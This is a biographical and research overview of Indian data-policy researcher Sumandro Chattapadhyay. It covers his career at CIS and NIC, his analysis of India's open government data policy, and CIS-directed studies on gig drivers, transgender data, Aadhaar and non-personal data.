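# Sumandro Chattapadhyay: career and research on data and the internet in India

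## Education and career, from Visva-Bharati to the National Informatics Centre

Sumandro Chattapadhyay is an Indian researcher who works on government data, digital infrastructure and internet studies. After earning two degrees in economics, Chattapadhyay worked on urban planning and mapping, then moved towards data policy around 2012. In January 2015, Chattapadhyay became research director of the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit in Bengaluru. A 2023 paper lists Chattapadhyay's affiliation as the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the Indian government's technology agency.

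The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) does academic and policy research on the internet and digital technologies. It was founded in 2008, according to *Sunil Abraham*, a biographical page about one of its co-founders. CIS's author page for Chattapadhyay, *Sumandro Chattapadhyay*, lists the organisation's subjects, including accessibility for people with disabilities, copyright, telecommunications reform and privacy. The National Informatics Centre (NIC), under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, supplies technology to the central and state governments, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Towards Evidence-Based Policymaking*.

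Both organisations deal with open government data, which public bodies publish in machine-readable form under terms that let anyone reuse it. A scanned image of a table of rainfall readings would not qualify, even if anyone could download and republish it, because it is not machine-readable. NIC built the national open data portal to carry out a 2012 policy on data sharing, according to the *India data governance profile* by ESCAP, a United Nations regional commission. Chattapadhyay has worked on open government data from outside government and, later, with co-authors from the agency that runs the portal.

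### Economics and cities, 2003 to 2012

Most of what is known about the years before 2015 comes from a CV on the CIS website, which has the same title as the author page, *Sumandro Chattapadhyay*. The CV's newest entry is the CIS directorship, so it probably dates from 2015 or soon after. It is Chattapadhyay's own account, and many of the smaller jobs in it appear nowhere else, but an undated profile on Figshare, a site where researchers deposit their work, lists the same two universities and three of the same employers.

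Chattapadhyay took a BA in economics at Visva-Bharati, the university at Santiniketan in West Bengal, from 2003 to 2006, and an MA in economics at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi from 2006 to 2008.

Chattapadhyay's first job after the MA was at the same university but had little to do with economics. From September 2008 to February 2009, Chattapadhyay assisted Janaki Abraham of the Women's Studies Programme, preparing an annotated bibliography on gender and space and a syllabus for a master's course on the subject. During a fellowship at Greha, in Delhi, from March to August 2009, Chattapadhyay brought residents and government departments together to plan local amenities, and developed guidelines for "newly regularised colonies", neighbourhoods that had grown up without official approval and had only recently obtained it. In October and November 2009, Chattapadhyay worked for Research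 Initiatives, Bangladesh, evaluating action research projects, in which researchers and the people they study try to change a situation together.

A longer post began in June 2010 at the MOD Institute in Bengaluru, where Chattapadhyay administered and carried out research on the transformation of Indian cities. From April 2011 to January 2012, Chattapadhyay was also on a team at Alchemy Urban Systems, a private company, that did a study for a ministerial task force on affordable housing. The team examined how selected states approved proposals for housing built by public-private partnerships, and which laws applied. "Space is the Yantra", an essay on urban design written with V. Naresh Narasimhan and Anne-Katrin Fenk, came out in July 2011. In December 2011, Chattapadhyay gave a talk in Delhi for GIZ, the German development agency, on what small builders could contribute to Rajiv Awas Yojana,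 a national programme to rid cities of slums.

In May 2011, Chattapadhyay took a first job dedicated to data, as a project associate at Azim Premji University in Bengaluru. According to the CV, the work was to plan and manage data analysis and visualisation across disciplines, for use in teaching, learning and decision-making. Chattapadhyay held this post alongside the one at the MOD Institute, and both ended in April 2012.

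### Maps, water data and workshops

Chattapadhyay's first recorded contact with CIS had come earlier, through a workshop called Maps for Making Change. CIS ran it between December 2009 and April 2010 with the Tactical Technology Collective, a group that trains activists to use digital tools. Chattapadhyay's project was an online archive and map of buildings demolished in Kolkata since 1990, to which other people could contribute.

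In January 2012 Chattapadhyay ran a ten-day workshop at the National Institute of Design on the history and techniques of critical geography, the branch of geography concerned with whose interests a map or plan serves. The next month, undergraduates from American universities explored and mapped Delhi in a four-day course Chattapadhyay taught there. A three-day workshop for Transparent Chennai in August covered data more generally, including ways to collect, analyse and visualise it, and was attended by activists, researchers and students.

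In March 2012, between those workshops, Chattapadhyay joined DataMeet, an Indian community of people interested in open data and data science. The CV lists Chattapadhyay as a member, with no office or particular project, and the Figshare profile uses the phrase "an involved member".

The most ambitious of the training jobs took place in October 2012, when Chattapadhyay and Sunil Abraham of CIS led two five-day workshops for the Iraq office of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). One covered drafting a government data policy. In the other, participants built scenarios for how people might use the data, since a policy on releasing data does little good if nobody has considered who would want it and why. There is no record of whether the Iraqi government adopted anything from the drafts. Working with Abraham, a co-founder and former executive director of CIS (*Sunil Abraham*), may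 have helped lead to Chattapadhyay's paid work for the organisation, which began two months later.

From February to December 2013, Chattapadhyay also visualised national datasets on water and rainfall for Arghyam, a Bengaluru water foundation. The project produced a website but apparently no research paper. The Kolkata map and the Iraq workshops also seem not to have led to papers, and the CV is the only source for all three projects.

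The CV lists technical skills that fit this kind of work: HTML and CSS, "elementary JavaScript", the statistical program R, two graphics programs, and several systems for publishing websites and online collections. These skills are suited to analysing data and putting it on the web. They would not be enough to build a large data platform, although Chattapadhyay's name later appears on a paper about one.

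### From consultant to research director

Chattapadhyay became a research consultant at CIS in December 2012. He worked on open data, internet governance, access to knowledge and open access (the free online availability of scholarly work), and did some data visualisation.

In January 2013, alongside other commitments, Chattapadhyay became a research associate at Sarai, a programme on media and urban life at the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, a research institute in Delhi. For Sarai's project on "media and information infrastructures", Chattapadhyay wrote proposals, coordinated the work and researched how the Indian state deploys and controls information systems. One result was a November 2013 conference paper on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. Chattapadhyay placed the scheme within the longer history of electronic government in India, whereas much of the public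 discussion treated it as new. Another paper, a critique of smart cities, was accepted at a geography conference in August 2013, but Chattapadhyay did not present it.

In April 2013 Chattapadhyay also took charge of an Indian study of organisations that obtain government data and make it usable for others. The study was part of an international project of the World Wide Web Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre. Between August and October that year, Chattapadhyay did the online research on Bangladesh, India and Pakistan for the foundation's Open Data Barometer, which compares countries' progress on open data.

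For much of 2013, Chattapadhyay worked for CIS, Sarai, the Web Foundation and Arghyam at the same time. The CIS consultancy, the Sarai post and the Web Foundation study all ended in December 2014, and the directorship at CIS began the next month. By then Chattapadhyay had known the organisation for five years, as a workshop participant, its co-founder's partner in Iraq and a consultant. As director, Chattapadhyay led academic and creative research, including the researchers@work programme.

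### Where the record becomes unclear

No available CV covers Chattapadhyay's career after January 2015, so this account of those years relies on profiles, bylines and staff lists, which do not agree with one another.

Several undated profiles list Chattapadhyay as "Research Director" at CIS, including one on the website of the Reuters Institute, the journalism research centre at Oxford, and one from TechCamp, a United States government training programme for which Chattapadhyay was a trainer. The Figshare profile gives the same title and probably dates from around 2015, because it describes the open data study as recently completed. An undated page on Zotero, a reference management service, lists CIS as the affiliation and New Delhi as the location. Such profiles often stay online for years after someone changes jobs, so they are good evidence that Chattapadhyay held the post but poor evidence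 of how long.

On the later Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) author page, Chattapadhyay is "a Director" who co-leads researchers@work and has policy interests in data governance and the digital economy. The change of title may mean that several people shared the leadership, though no source explains it. The page is undated, but its newest upload is from 26 February 2021 and nine others date from the eight months before, so Chattapadhyay was evidently still active at CIS that winter.

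The Centre for Internet and Society (2022) named a team of eight for an online conference in May 2022 and added "with inputs by Sumandro Chattapadhyay". That credit could describe either a director with other duties or a former colleague who had offered advice.

Chattapadhyay has a different affiliation in NCEG's *Compendium of e-Governance Initiatives 2023* (2023), a volume of papers from India's national conference on e-governance. A chapter on how to describe datasets for a national data exchange lists Chattapadhyay as the last of five authors, with the affiliation "NIC, MeitY" (MeitY is the ministry) and no job title. This does not prove a staff post at NIC, because affiliations in the volume can cover people working on quite different terms. The opening chapter, on cloud computing, has three authors whose affiliation in the table of contents is simply the ministry, but the chapter itself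 identifies one of them as a "Senior Consultant".

Working on the exchange did not require a job at NIC either. CivicDataLab, an outside organisation, reports in *Building a Unified National Data Exchange Platform for Better Data Governance* that it created the platform jointly with NIC, from early strategy to the finished components. CivicDataLab's account does not mention Chattapadhyay, and no other source connects the two. But it shows that NIC brought in outside people, which leaves at least three possibilities for Chattapadhyay's role: a staff job, a consultancy, or work on the project through another employer.

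A second paper on the exchange suggests an even looser connection to NIC. Chattapadhyay and six others wrote it for ICEGOV, a conference on electronic governance held in Pretoria from 1 to 4 October 2024 (Chun, Karuri-Sebina and colleagues, 2024, *Proceedings of the 17th International Conference on Theory and Practice*). ICEGOV's *Accepted Papers* lists the six co-authors under NIC but gives only "India" for Chattapadhyay. The connection may have ended by then, or the institution field may have been left blank in the submission form. The organisers took these details straight from the submission system and left their accuracy to the authors, and at least one other person on the list, Harekrishna Misra, also has a country but no institution.

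The best evidence on the CIS side is Krishna's staff list, *CIS Team*, last modified on 28 June 2024. It includes staff from the executive director to the office assistant, as well as two non-resident fellows, but not Chattapadhyay. The list is detailed enough that an oversight seems unlikely, so the CIS post had almost certainly ended by that date.

Chattapadhyay therefore left CIS sometime between February 2021 and June 2024. Chattapadhyay may well have left before the NIC byline of 2023, but could also have been working for both organisations then, having worked for CIS and three others at the same time in 2013. No source gives the leaving date or the terms of the work with NIC.

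Chattapadhyay's current job is also unknown. An undated profile on DHDharti, a digital humanities site, describes Chattapadhyay as "a researcher" with interests ranging from critical theory and geopolitics to data infrastructures, but does not list an employer.

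## Policy analysis and surveys of open government data

Most of Chattapadhyay's early research on government data concerns the National Data Sharing and Accessibility Policy (NDSAP), which requires India's central government bodies to publish their shareable, non-sensitive data. The government notified the policy in March 2012, seven years after the Right to Information (RTI) Act gave citizens a legal way to demand information from public authorities. The RTI Act works mainly on request, while NDSAP was meant to make data public before anyone had to ask for it.

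### The 2013 paper on NDSAP

Chattapadhyay presented a four-page analysis of the policy, *Towards an Expanded and Integrated Open Government Data Agenda for India*, at the ICEGOV conference in Seoul in October 2013. The analysis started from a problem that Harlan Yu and David Robinson had raised the year before, that the phrase "open government data" conflates accountable government with reusable data. A government can publish reusable data, such as bus timetables, without being accountable. Chattapadhyay therefore read NDSAP alongside India's wider plans for electronic government. The national plan of 2006 consisted largely of 27 projects to digitise particular services, such as income tax, and gave much less attention to citizens' role in government.

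NDSAP covers the ministries, departments and autonomous bodies of the central government. Data is "non-sensitive" if no central law forbids its release, which rules out individual census records. It is "shareable" if the agency that created it declares it so. This is a large loophole, since an agency can withhold a dataset by not declaring it shareable. Agencies must supply data that meets both conditions in forms that people and machines can read, keep it up to date, and follow NIC's standards for files and metadata, the structured information that describes a dataset so that others can find and use it. NIC launched the portal for this data, data.gov.in, in May 2012.

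Chattapadhyay's main legal criticism was that NDSAP did not require an open licence, which gives standing permission to reuse and redistribute data. Without one, somebody who downloads a rainfall table cannot be sure they are allowed to republish it or build a paid service on it. The policy met other tests of openness, such as machine-readability, but Chattapadhyay concluded that, strictly speaking, it was not an open government data policy. CIS had commented on the 2011 draft, but the final version did not reflect its comments.

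The paper also makes three proposals, one of which is interoperability, meaning that agencies can exchange data between their systems and agree on how to interpret it. The 2006 plan had no standard framework for this. Chattapadhyay hoped that NDSAP would push agencies towards interoperability, because they would have to reorganise their own records to contribute to a common portal, and could save money by doing so.

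Another proposal was to let people get data locally. Chattapadhyay imagined a person walking into a police station, seeing the neighbourhood's crime records on a screen, and taking away a printed or digital copy. The central portal would still hold the data, but bodies such as municipalities and government schools would have administrative rights to publish through it. Citizens' groups could share the data themselves where an agency could not or would not. This part of the paper has most to do with accountability, because residents would be reading the records of the station that is supposed to protect them.

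The remaining proposal was to join NDSAP to the RTI Act. Chattapadhyay judged NDSAP's means of enforcing compliance "much weaker" than the Act's. Chattapadhyay's notes on an April 2013 workshop for the officials who prepared ministries' data, reprinted on the research project's blog, give the reason. HasGeek's *Can Open Data Open Up Internet Governance?* (2013) explains that NDSAP is not a statutory directive, so the government cannot punish an agency for ignoring it. NIC had to persuade ministries by showing them what other people could do with their data.

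The RTI Act was legally binding, but it did not specify how agencies should host what they disclosed and left each to build its own website. A government memo of April 2013 had just ordered agencies to list all their datasets, mark which were public, and publish the RTI requests they received and their replies. Chattapadhyay wanted agencies to handle these duties together with their NDSAP duties. Anyone could then have used the compulsory lists to see which datasets were missing from the portal.

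Close reading works well for finding a missing licence or a weak enforcement clause, and anyone can check the result against the policy. It is less useful for assessing the hope expressed in the paper that ministries would reorganise their records for a portal. That depended on how officials behaved, and in 2013 the policy was barely a year old.

Chattapadhyay applied the same method to Aadhaar in the conference paper of November 2013. In *Datengarten 45*, a Berlin talk the following July that drew on the same research, Chattapadhyay (2014) argued that Aadhaar was new more for its "identity platform" than for the biometric and personal details it collected. Many government agencies and companies could use this one system to track their dealings with a person. Most Indian critics had approached the scheme through law and society, whereas Chattapadhyay worked from the reports and technical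 documents of the authority that issues the numbers. Those documents are strong evidence of what the designers intended, but not of what happened when people tried to use the system.

### Surveying the users of government data

In the Seoul paper, Chattapadhyay acknowledged that research on the demand for open data in India was "severely lacking". Chattapadhyay and Zainab Bawa were already working to fill that gap with a study at HasGeek, a Bengaluru firm, as part of the Web Foundation's international project.

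The two researchers originally planned to compare organisations working on urban development in Ahmedabad, Bengaluru, Delhi, Mumbai and Pune. They wanted to know how the RTI Act and NDSAP had changed the way these groups handled data, and whether the groups' experience could improve the policy. By June 2013 they had dropped the urban focus as a distraction. According to HasGeek, early conversations had also revealed a split between RTI activists and open data advocates, who disagreed about technology, the purpose of data and how closely to work with the state. The split was awkward for Chattapadhyay's proposal to join the two regimes, because its most likely campaigners belonged to separate movements.

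The new subject was the data intermediary, an organisation that makes data usable for others. In an initial questionnaire in *Survey of Open Data Practices in India*, Sumandro and Zainab asked organisations whether they saw themselves as intermediaries, what they did with data, and whether they thought of their material as "data" or "information". They excluded media companies that didn't do data journalism, and looked for "substantial transformation" of the raw data, such as cleaning or visualising it. The researchers' notes from a meeting that July use a looser definition, which includes organisations that pass data on unchanged.

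To find organisations for the in-depth research, they started with ones they knew, asked those to suggest others, and traced where particular datasets went. They expected this to favour large, technically sophisticated organisations in cities. They accepted the bias because such organisations were closest to the sources of government data and would be the first affected by a change in policy. Such a sample can reveal practices and obstacles, but not how common they are across India.

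In *Access and use of government data by research and advocacy organisations*, Chattapadhyay (2014) studied selected non-governmental, non-commercial organisations. The main finding was that most had yet to make substantial use of the data.gov.in portal, although they had worked with national government data since before the portal existed. The sample was biased towards well-equipped city organisations. If they were hardly using the portal two years after its launch, small rural ones were probably not using it much either.

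In *Opening government data through mediation*, the final report to the funders, Chattapadhyay (2014) observed that the difficulty with official data often lies in analysing it, and that intermediaries may need to share their findings as well as the cleaned-up data. More datasets would therefore not necessarily have helped. Regular users can also help the government by checking the quality of its data and demanding what is missing.

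In 2013, Chattapadhyay also did broader but less detailed research for the Web Foundation's Open Data Barometer, searching online for evidence of policy, supply and early impacts in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Online research works well for finding out whether a country has a data policy or has published a particular dataset, but it would easily miss an advocacy group that uses the data in meetings and never writes about it.

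### Comparing intermediaries across countries

*Open Data Intermediaries in Developing Countries* (van Schalkwyk, Cañares et al., 2016) drew on 17 case studies from the same international project, including the Indian one. Chattapadhyay, by then at CIS, wrote the paper with François van Schalkwyk and Alexander Andrason of Stellenbosch University in South Africa and Michael Cañares of a consultancy in the Philippines. They identified 32 intermediaries, 27 in Asia and five in Africa. Most were in Asia because the Asian case studies had covered intermediaries more closely.

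Under their definition, an open data intermediary is part of a supply chain that includes an open dataset, stands between two other parties in that chain, and enables a use of open data that might not otherwise have happened. It can qualify without handling data, for example by brokering an agreement between a ministry and a charity. But there must be evidence that someone further along the chain used the result, because otherwise it counts as the last user.

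The four authors drew their theory from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He argued that people act within a "field", a social setting with its own rules, and bring to it a "habitus", the lasting dispositions they have acquired, and various kinds of "capital", or advantages. What counts as an advantage depends on the field, so skill at cleaning spreadsheets may be valued in a statistics office but not among parents who cannot read.

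The article also expresses this in symbols. A supplier α holds data that a user β lacks, and an intermediary γ connects them. Each has a path through the field, written f(α), f(β) and f(γ). The closer the intermediary's path is to both of the others, the more likely the data is to reach the user. If the supplier and user are too far apart for one intermediary to be close to both, a chain of intermediaries can connect them, each close to its neighbours. The article uses this notation to state the idea and does not measure any distances.

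They did estimate which kinds of capital each intermediary had used to make its connection:

| Kind of capital | Meaning | Share of the 32 intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Skill in collecting, cleaning and reworking data | 97% |
| Social | Contacts and networks | 31% |
| Economic | Money and other assets | 9% |
| Cultural | Knowledge and qualifications | 6% |
| Symbolic | Reputation | 3% |

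The article's text gives 6% for economic capital, but that figure is for intermediaries that combined economic with technical capital. The two numbers could both be right if the one organisation without technical capital relied on economic capital.

A South African case shows how intermediaries can work in a chain. One had long-standing contacts in the government department that collected data on universities, and could obtain and organise closed data. The second, a research organisation, had a reputation that made readers trust the published figures and a grant to pay for the first's services. In India, the Karnataka Learning Partnership had the technical skill to publish school data but acknowledged that its website excluded most of the parents it wanted to reach, many of whom could not read or get online. Another Indian organisation, the Accountability Initiative, filed RTI applications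 to obtain data it needed, and so was already combining the two routes to government data that Chattapadhyay had wanted the state to join.

van Schalkwyk and colleagues concluded that technical skill is seldom enough and that several intermediaries with different strengths may make use more likely. The cases illustrate this well but do not test it. The authors inferred each organisation's capital mainly from existing case studies, some of them their own, that had not set out to measure it, and they did not compare the results of long chains with those of short ones. The requirement for evidence of use also tilts the sample towards success. They raised a further doubt themselves: an organisation may get its start through its founders' contacts or qualifications and acquire the technical skill later, in which case the 97% overstates the importance of that skill.

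The same four authors had already made the case for several intermediaries in an earlier version of the research, presented in the Web Foundation's *Open Data Intermediaries in Developing Countries* (2015). Their practical advice was for donors, on whom most of the intermediaries depended. In an excerpt on the CIS website, van Schalkwyk and colleagues suggested that funders ask applicants exactly who would use their data and what links they had to those people, or give grants to partnerships instead of single organisations.

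### India's data policy after 2013

The criticism about licensing has held up best. In 2016 the government released a draft open data licence, in which it acknowledged that the licence for data under NDSAP had "remained unspecified till now". The Centre for Internet & Society (2016), where Chattapadhyay was research director, was on the drafting committee and reported contributing substantially. The draft let anyone use, adapt and redistribute the data, for profit or otherwise, if they credited the source. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's final notification, *Government Open Data License* (2017), is dated 10 February 2017, almost five years after NDSAP.

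Not every agency used an open licence, even when one was available. In May 2017 the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, was offering topographic maps to the public through its own portal. In *Open Data*, Chattapadhyay criticised the portal for not meeting NDSAP's requirements for open standards and an open licence.

Data.gov.in has grown to more than 600,000 datasets, according to *Neither A Pat On The Back Nor A Slap On The Wrist*, the Secretariat's account of an NIC workshop held about 12 years after the portal's launch. Participants still complained of missing datasets and of columns that nobody could interpret because they lacked metadata. The director of one budget research group said it spent about 65% of its budget making government data machine-readable. Data intermediaries still had to do this work after a decade of NDSAP.

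By the same account, interoperability has improved but is still incomplete. One speaker at the workshop pointed out that the central bank and the census could give different counts of India's districts. In September 2026 the statistics ministry's top official, Saurabh Garg, described a five-step process through which central and state governments were building "harmonised data infrastructure", according to Business Standard's *Govt taking steps to build harmonised data infrastructure* (2026). Three days later he called for data to flow freely across ministries and states, Business Standard's *Mospi secy calls for breaking data silos* (2026) reported. Chattapadhyay had identified a real problem in 2013, but was too hopeful that contributing to a portal would push agencies to solve it.

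The record on local supply is mixed. A brochure on data.gov.in, the Ministry of Electronics & Information Technology's *Open Government Data Platform India* (2025), offers states and city governments their own portals on NIC's infrastructure and links to those of six states, including Tamil Nadu and Kerala. This is close to what Chattapadhyay proposed for municipalities. The platform also has application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software fetch data automatically, as the 2013 paper recommended. However, few states had adopted a policy like NDSAP by the time of the NIC workshop, and a city portal still falls well short of showing data on a screen in a police station.

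The central government has meanwhile added more outlets for data. The statistics ministry launched a dashboard of selected state-level figures in November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt rolls out state dashboard on eSankhyiki portal for subnational data* (2026). India Education Diary's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026) describes AIKosh, a national platform for datasets and AI models. Both are separate from data.gov.in, but the central government still supplies the data, whereas Chattapadhyay had wanted local bodies to publish it.

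Of the three proposals, integration with the RTI Act is the least evident in the licence. The 2016 draft mentions the Act only to exclude data whose publication might violate its exemptions, so it adopted the Act's limits on disclosure but not its powers to compel disclosure. The weakness in enforcement has also reappeared in newer policy. A 2026 draft framework for electricity data would put 66 datasets on a national portal, but states, utilities and private firms could choose whether to take part, according to Mishra's *India’s draft power data framework aims to make electricity sector data public*. As of October, the framework was due to launch that month, with machine-readable datasets and APIs for "authorised users", according to Business Standard's *Electricity data sharing framework to launch this month* (2026).

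## Research directed at the Centre for Internet and Society

Chattapadhyay wrote or co-wrote the open data papers, but a research director also edits, reviews and helps to plan other people's work. The author page on the Centre for Internet and Society website makes these roles hard to tell apart because its latest entries are files and pages that Chattapadhyay posted, most of which have other authors. The credits inside each document show more reliably who did what.

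The job combined academic research with policy work. According to the Reuters Institute profile, Chattapadhyay led and contributed to researchers@work (RAW), the CIS programme for academic and creative research. Many sessions at RAW's annual conference were about how people live online. The policy work covered open data, free software, electronic government, digital identity and digital labour. TechCamp lists Chattapadhyay's research interests as the history and politics of computing in India, data infrastructures and economies, and computational methods in the arts, humanities and social sciences. The academic and policy work overlapped. CIS published studies of taxi drivers, identity documents and food rations under RAW, although all three had obvious policy uses.

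### Digital humanities

In 2016 Chattapadhyay and Puthiya Purayil Sneha, a colleague at CIS, wrote a short statement on digital humanities, the use and study of digital methods in subjects such as history and literature. They described the field as including writing software, creating research tools, building and reorganising archives, developing theory and rethinking teaching. Chattapadhyay's earlier online archive of demolished buildings in Kolkata would fit this description.

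They wanted scholars to adapt humanities methods to digital objects and to develop digital methods for studying traditional ones. For instance, a film scholar might apply close analysis to online video, and a literary scholar might use software to search thousands of novels.

They also insisted that Indian scholars using digital methods should engage afresh with "the politics of Humanities knowledge". They did not define the phrase, but it seems to cover who produces such knowledge, where, and for whose purposes. Over the previous two decades, new media had changed how Indians made, distributed and consumed culture, and public and private institutions had begun to demand teaching that put the humanities to practical use. At the same time, the state and parts of society had reacted to humanities work with indifference, intolerance and sometimes violence, and scholars would gain little from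 learning new software if they had nowhere to work freely.

Sneha and Chattapadhyay therefore urged scholars to create new places for research and stop privileging the university. They saw digital media as part of this response. But they gave no examples of the hostility they described, and moving online does not protect anyone from a hostile state. They also left open whether digital humanities was a field or just a common name for work that did not fit existing disciplines.

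### The Internet Researchers' Conference

RAW had already begun creating such a place with its annual Internet Researchers' Conference. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Internet Researchers' Conference (IRC) 2016* (2015), the call for the first conference, invited sessions on "Studying Internet in India" and included documentation, theory, measurement and representation as forms of study. Jawaharlal Nehru University hosted that conference in February 2016, and an information technology institute in Bengaluru partnered on the next in March 2017. According to the Centre's 2022 programme, the organisers then moved the conference away from universities, to the Sambhaavnaa Institute in Himachal Pradesh and Lamakaan in Hyderabad.

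Chattapadhyay evidently helped to organise the first conference. Six months later, in *IIRC*, Chattapadhyay (2016) wrote as one of a group still struggling to put its thoughts and documentation in order. The title, online shorthand for "if I remember correctly", plays on the conference's initials, IRC, which are also those of an early internet chat system. There is little evidence that Chattapadhyay gave talks elsewhere during the CIS years, and the TechCamp profile gives no session or date for Chattapadhyay's training work.

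### App-based drivers

In 2020 CIS published two reports by the Indian Federation of App-based Transport Workers (IFAT) and the Delhi office of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). The first, *Protecting Workers in the Digital Platform Economy*, is about the health and safety of drivers for Ola and Uber, India's main ride-hailing companies. Between July and November 2019, the organisers sent drivers an online questionnaire through WhatsApp. They received 2,128 responses from six cities, more than half of them from Bengaluru.

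About 61% of respondents named backache as a major health problem. Of those who answered questions about the previous 12 months, 70% had faced a violent customer and 60% had been harassed by the police. In Bengaluru, Chennai and Hyderabad, 75% had less than 20,000 rupees a month left after paying for fuel, vehicle loans, commission and penalties.

Two of the headline figures are exaggerated. In their press release, IFAT and ITF announced that 95.3% of drivers had no insurance of any kind, but that is the share who received no social security from the companies. Asked who had provided their insurance, about 74% answered "nobody", and most of the others had bought their own or obtained it through a union. IFAT and ITF also stated that 72.8% of drivers in the three southern cities drove for close to 20 hours a day, but this appears to be the share who worked eight to 20 hours and earned less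 than 20,000 rupees a month. About 49% reported working 14 to 20 hours.

All the respondents were men, and some struggled to understand the questionnaire. Drivers with grievances may also have been more likely to answer a survey from a union. The federations thanked three CIS employees for help with post-production but did not mention Chattapadhyay.

In the second report, *Locking Down the Impact of COVID-19*, IFAT and ITF did credit Chattapadhyay, along with Aayush Rathi, Akash Sheshadri and Ambika Tandon of CIS, for contributing to its planning, design and editing. The report combines the 2019 survey with four others from March to June 2020, when lockdowns left many drivers and delivery workers without an income.

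The March survey of 5,964 respondents was about debt. Just over half had vehicle loans from public-sector banks, and monthly instalments averaged between 10,000 and 20,000 rupees. A later survey checked whether the companies' advertised relief had reached workers. About 90% of respondents had received no food from the companies, and 85% no money. Drivers also complained that Ola expected them to repay its weekly support after 45 days. In June, 70% of 2,716 respondents reported earning nothing after costs in the last week of May.

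IFAT used the surveys in its campaigns. On 21 March it wrote to the finance minister and the prime minister's office about loan repayments, and six days later India's central bank announced a moratorium. IFAT acknowledged that this might have been a coincidence, and it probably was, since the lockdown affected borrowers throughout the economy.

Each survey had different respondents and questions, so the series cannot show how the same workers' circumstances changed. The June questionnaire was also a call to join a protest, so it may have attracted the workers who were worst off. The weekly earnings results are even harder to interpret because the federations date them to the week before the lockdown in one place and to mid-April in another.

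Later evidence supports the general complaint about the companies. Fairwork (2024), which rates working conditions on Indian platforms, gave Ola and Uber zero out of ten. Some delivery companies, including Swiggy and Zomato, earned a point for protections such as accident insurance.

### Gender in official data

Chattapadhyay edited *Gendering of Development Data in India* (Brindaalakshmi.K, 2020), a four-part report on how official records treat transgender people. For the report, Brindaalakshmi.K interviewed 19 researchers, lawyers and activists between October and December 2018. All had played important parts in campaigns for transgender rights.

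In 2014 India's Supreme Court recognised people's right to identify themselves as male, female or transgender. Brindaalakshmi.K found that many officials did not consider the ruling binding. Many states still demanded surgery before they would record a transgender person as male or female, although some people could not afford it or had medical conditions that ruled it out. There was also no single procedure for changing a name and gender on every identity document, so people had to persuade one department after another, and some ended up with documents that did not match. The government treated this as a fault in data collection, but Brindaalakshmi.K argued that the system itself had produced the mismatches. Putting the procedures online reproduced the problems and sometimes made them worse.

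India's 2011 census was the first to offer "Other" as well as male and female. According to Brindaalakshmi.K, it recorded only a minority of transgender people, yet governments used its figures to allocate money for them. Brindaalakshmi.K was wary of seeking a better count, and argued that states should make all welfare programmes inclusive regardless of numbers. The report criticises "data fundamentalism", the researcher Kate Crawford's term for the belief that massive datasets always reflect objective truth.

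This argument works better for some services than for others. A state can give transgender people food rations without knowing how many there are, but it would need at least an estimate to budget for insurance that covers surgery. The interviews with 19 experts and campaigners are good evidence of how the rules fail, but they cannot show how often. They also took place before Parliament passed a law on transgender people's rights in 2019. Brindaalakshmi.K later gave a presentation at RAW's 2022 conference on how a lack of valid documents had kept transgender people from healthcare and COVID-19 vaccines.

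### Pensions and food rations in Odisha

Chattapadhyay had studied Aadhaar through official documents. In *Data Systems in Welfare* (2021), Sameet Panda investigated Aadhaar's effects on people in nine villages in Odisha, in eastern India. The study covers the "JAM trinity" of Jan Dhan bank accounts, Aadhaar and mobile phones, which the government links to deliver benefits. After a pilot in the state capital, Panda conducted 30 interviews and nine group discussions in the villages in late 2020.

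Of the 33 people whose answers Panda reports, 31 had a bank account, but only five had one with a phone number linked to it. None had a working debit card. A visit to the nearest branch took most of a day and cost 80 to 100 rupees, a large part of the 500 rupees a month that the central government paid to women with Jan Dhan accounts from April to June 2020. Of the 11 women who had such an account, six had received the money, three had not, and two did not know.

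Food rations depended on Aadhaar too. Five people with ration cards could not collect their food because they had no Aadhaar. One man had submitted his Aadhaar details twice without success, possibly because his ration card gave his name as "Santash" instead of "Santosh". Women were often taken off their parents' ration card when they married and then could not get onto their husband's family's card.

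Odisha paid pensions in cash, which many women preferred to bank transfers. In July and August 2020, the state told pensioners they would need Aadhaar to collect the money. It withdrew the requirement on 27 August, after a campaign by civil society groups, but continued to collect Aadhaar details.

Panda deliberately chose people whom technical problems had shut out of government programmes, so the study shows how exclusion happens but not how common it was. The state gave some indication of the scale when it deleted almost 1.9 million people from the ration database after they missed a September 2019 deadline to link their Aadhaar. Some of those entries may have been duplicates, but the villagers' experiences suggest that many were not. Panda also took part in the dispute, appearing in The Statesman's *Mandatory Aadhaar link may rob 11 lakh pensioners doles* as a "right to food campaigner"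 criticising the pension rule.

Ambika Tandon edited the study, and the credits do not mention Chattapadhyay, who posted it on the CIS website.

### The non-personal data framework

In July 2020 a government committee under Kris Gopalakrishnan proposed rules for non-personal data, which does not identify a person. Rainfall records are one example, and anonymised records of taxi journeys could be another. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, the committee wanted to encourage the sharing of such data for its economic and social value, and to prevent harm from its use. Bailey, Parsheera and Sane (2021) explain in *Comments on the Report by the Committee of Experts* that, to do this, it recommended a law that would give the state access to the data for public purposes. Chattapadhyay had previously worked on getting data from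 the government, but this proposal concerned the government's access to data held by companies.

Six CIS researchers wrote a response, *Inputs to the Report on the Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (Rathi, Nair and colleagues, 2020), which Chattapadhyay reviewed. It is dated 13 September, but he posted it on the CIS website only on 30 December, after the committee had revised its proposals.

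Much of the response concerns the power the framework would give the state. A "data trustee" would exercise a community's rights over data about it. The health ministry, for example, might be the trustee for data on diabetes among Indians. Rathi and colleagues pointed out that a single trustee might not serve both a marginalised group and the majority, since their interests could differ. A government body could also request data about people for whom it was the trustee. Rathi and colleagues recommended that communities appoint their own trustees and that any individual be able to complain about a trustee.

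Another weakness was that the committee counted anonymised personal data as non-personal, even though people can sometimes reverse anonymisation. A file of taxi journeys without names might still reveal where a regular passenger lives. Rathi and colleagues thought the committee's standard was lower than the one in the data protection bill then before Parliament, which required anonymisation to be irreversible. They also wanted the police to have to get a court's permission to use the data, and asked the committee to drop its plan to begin with health records.

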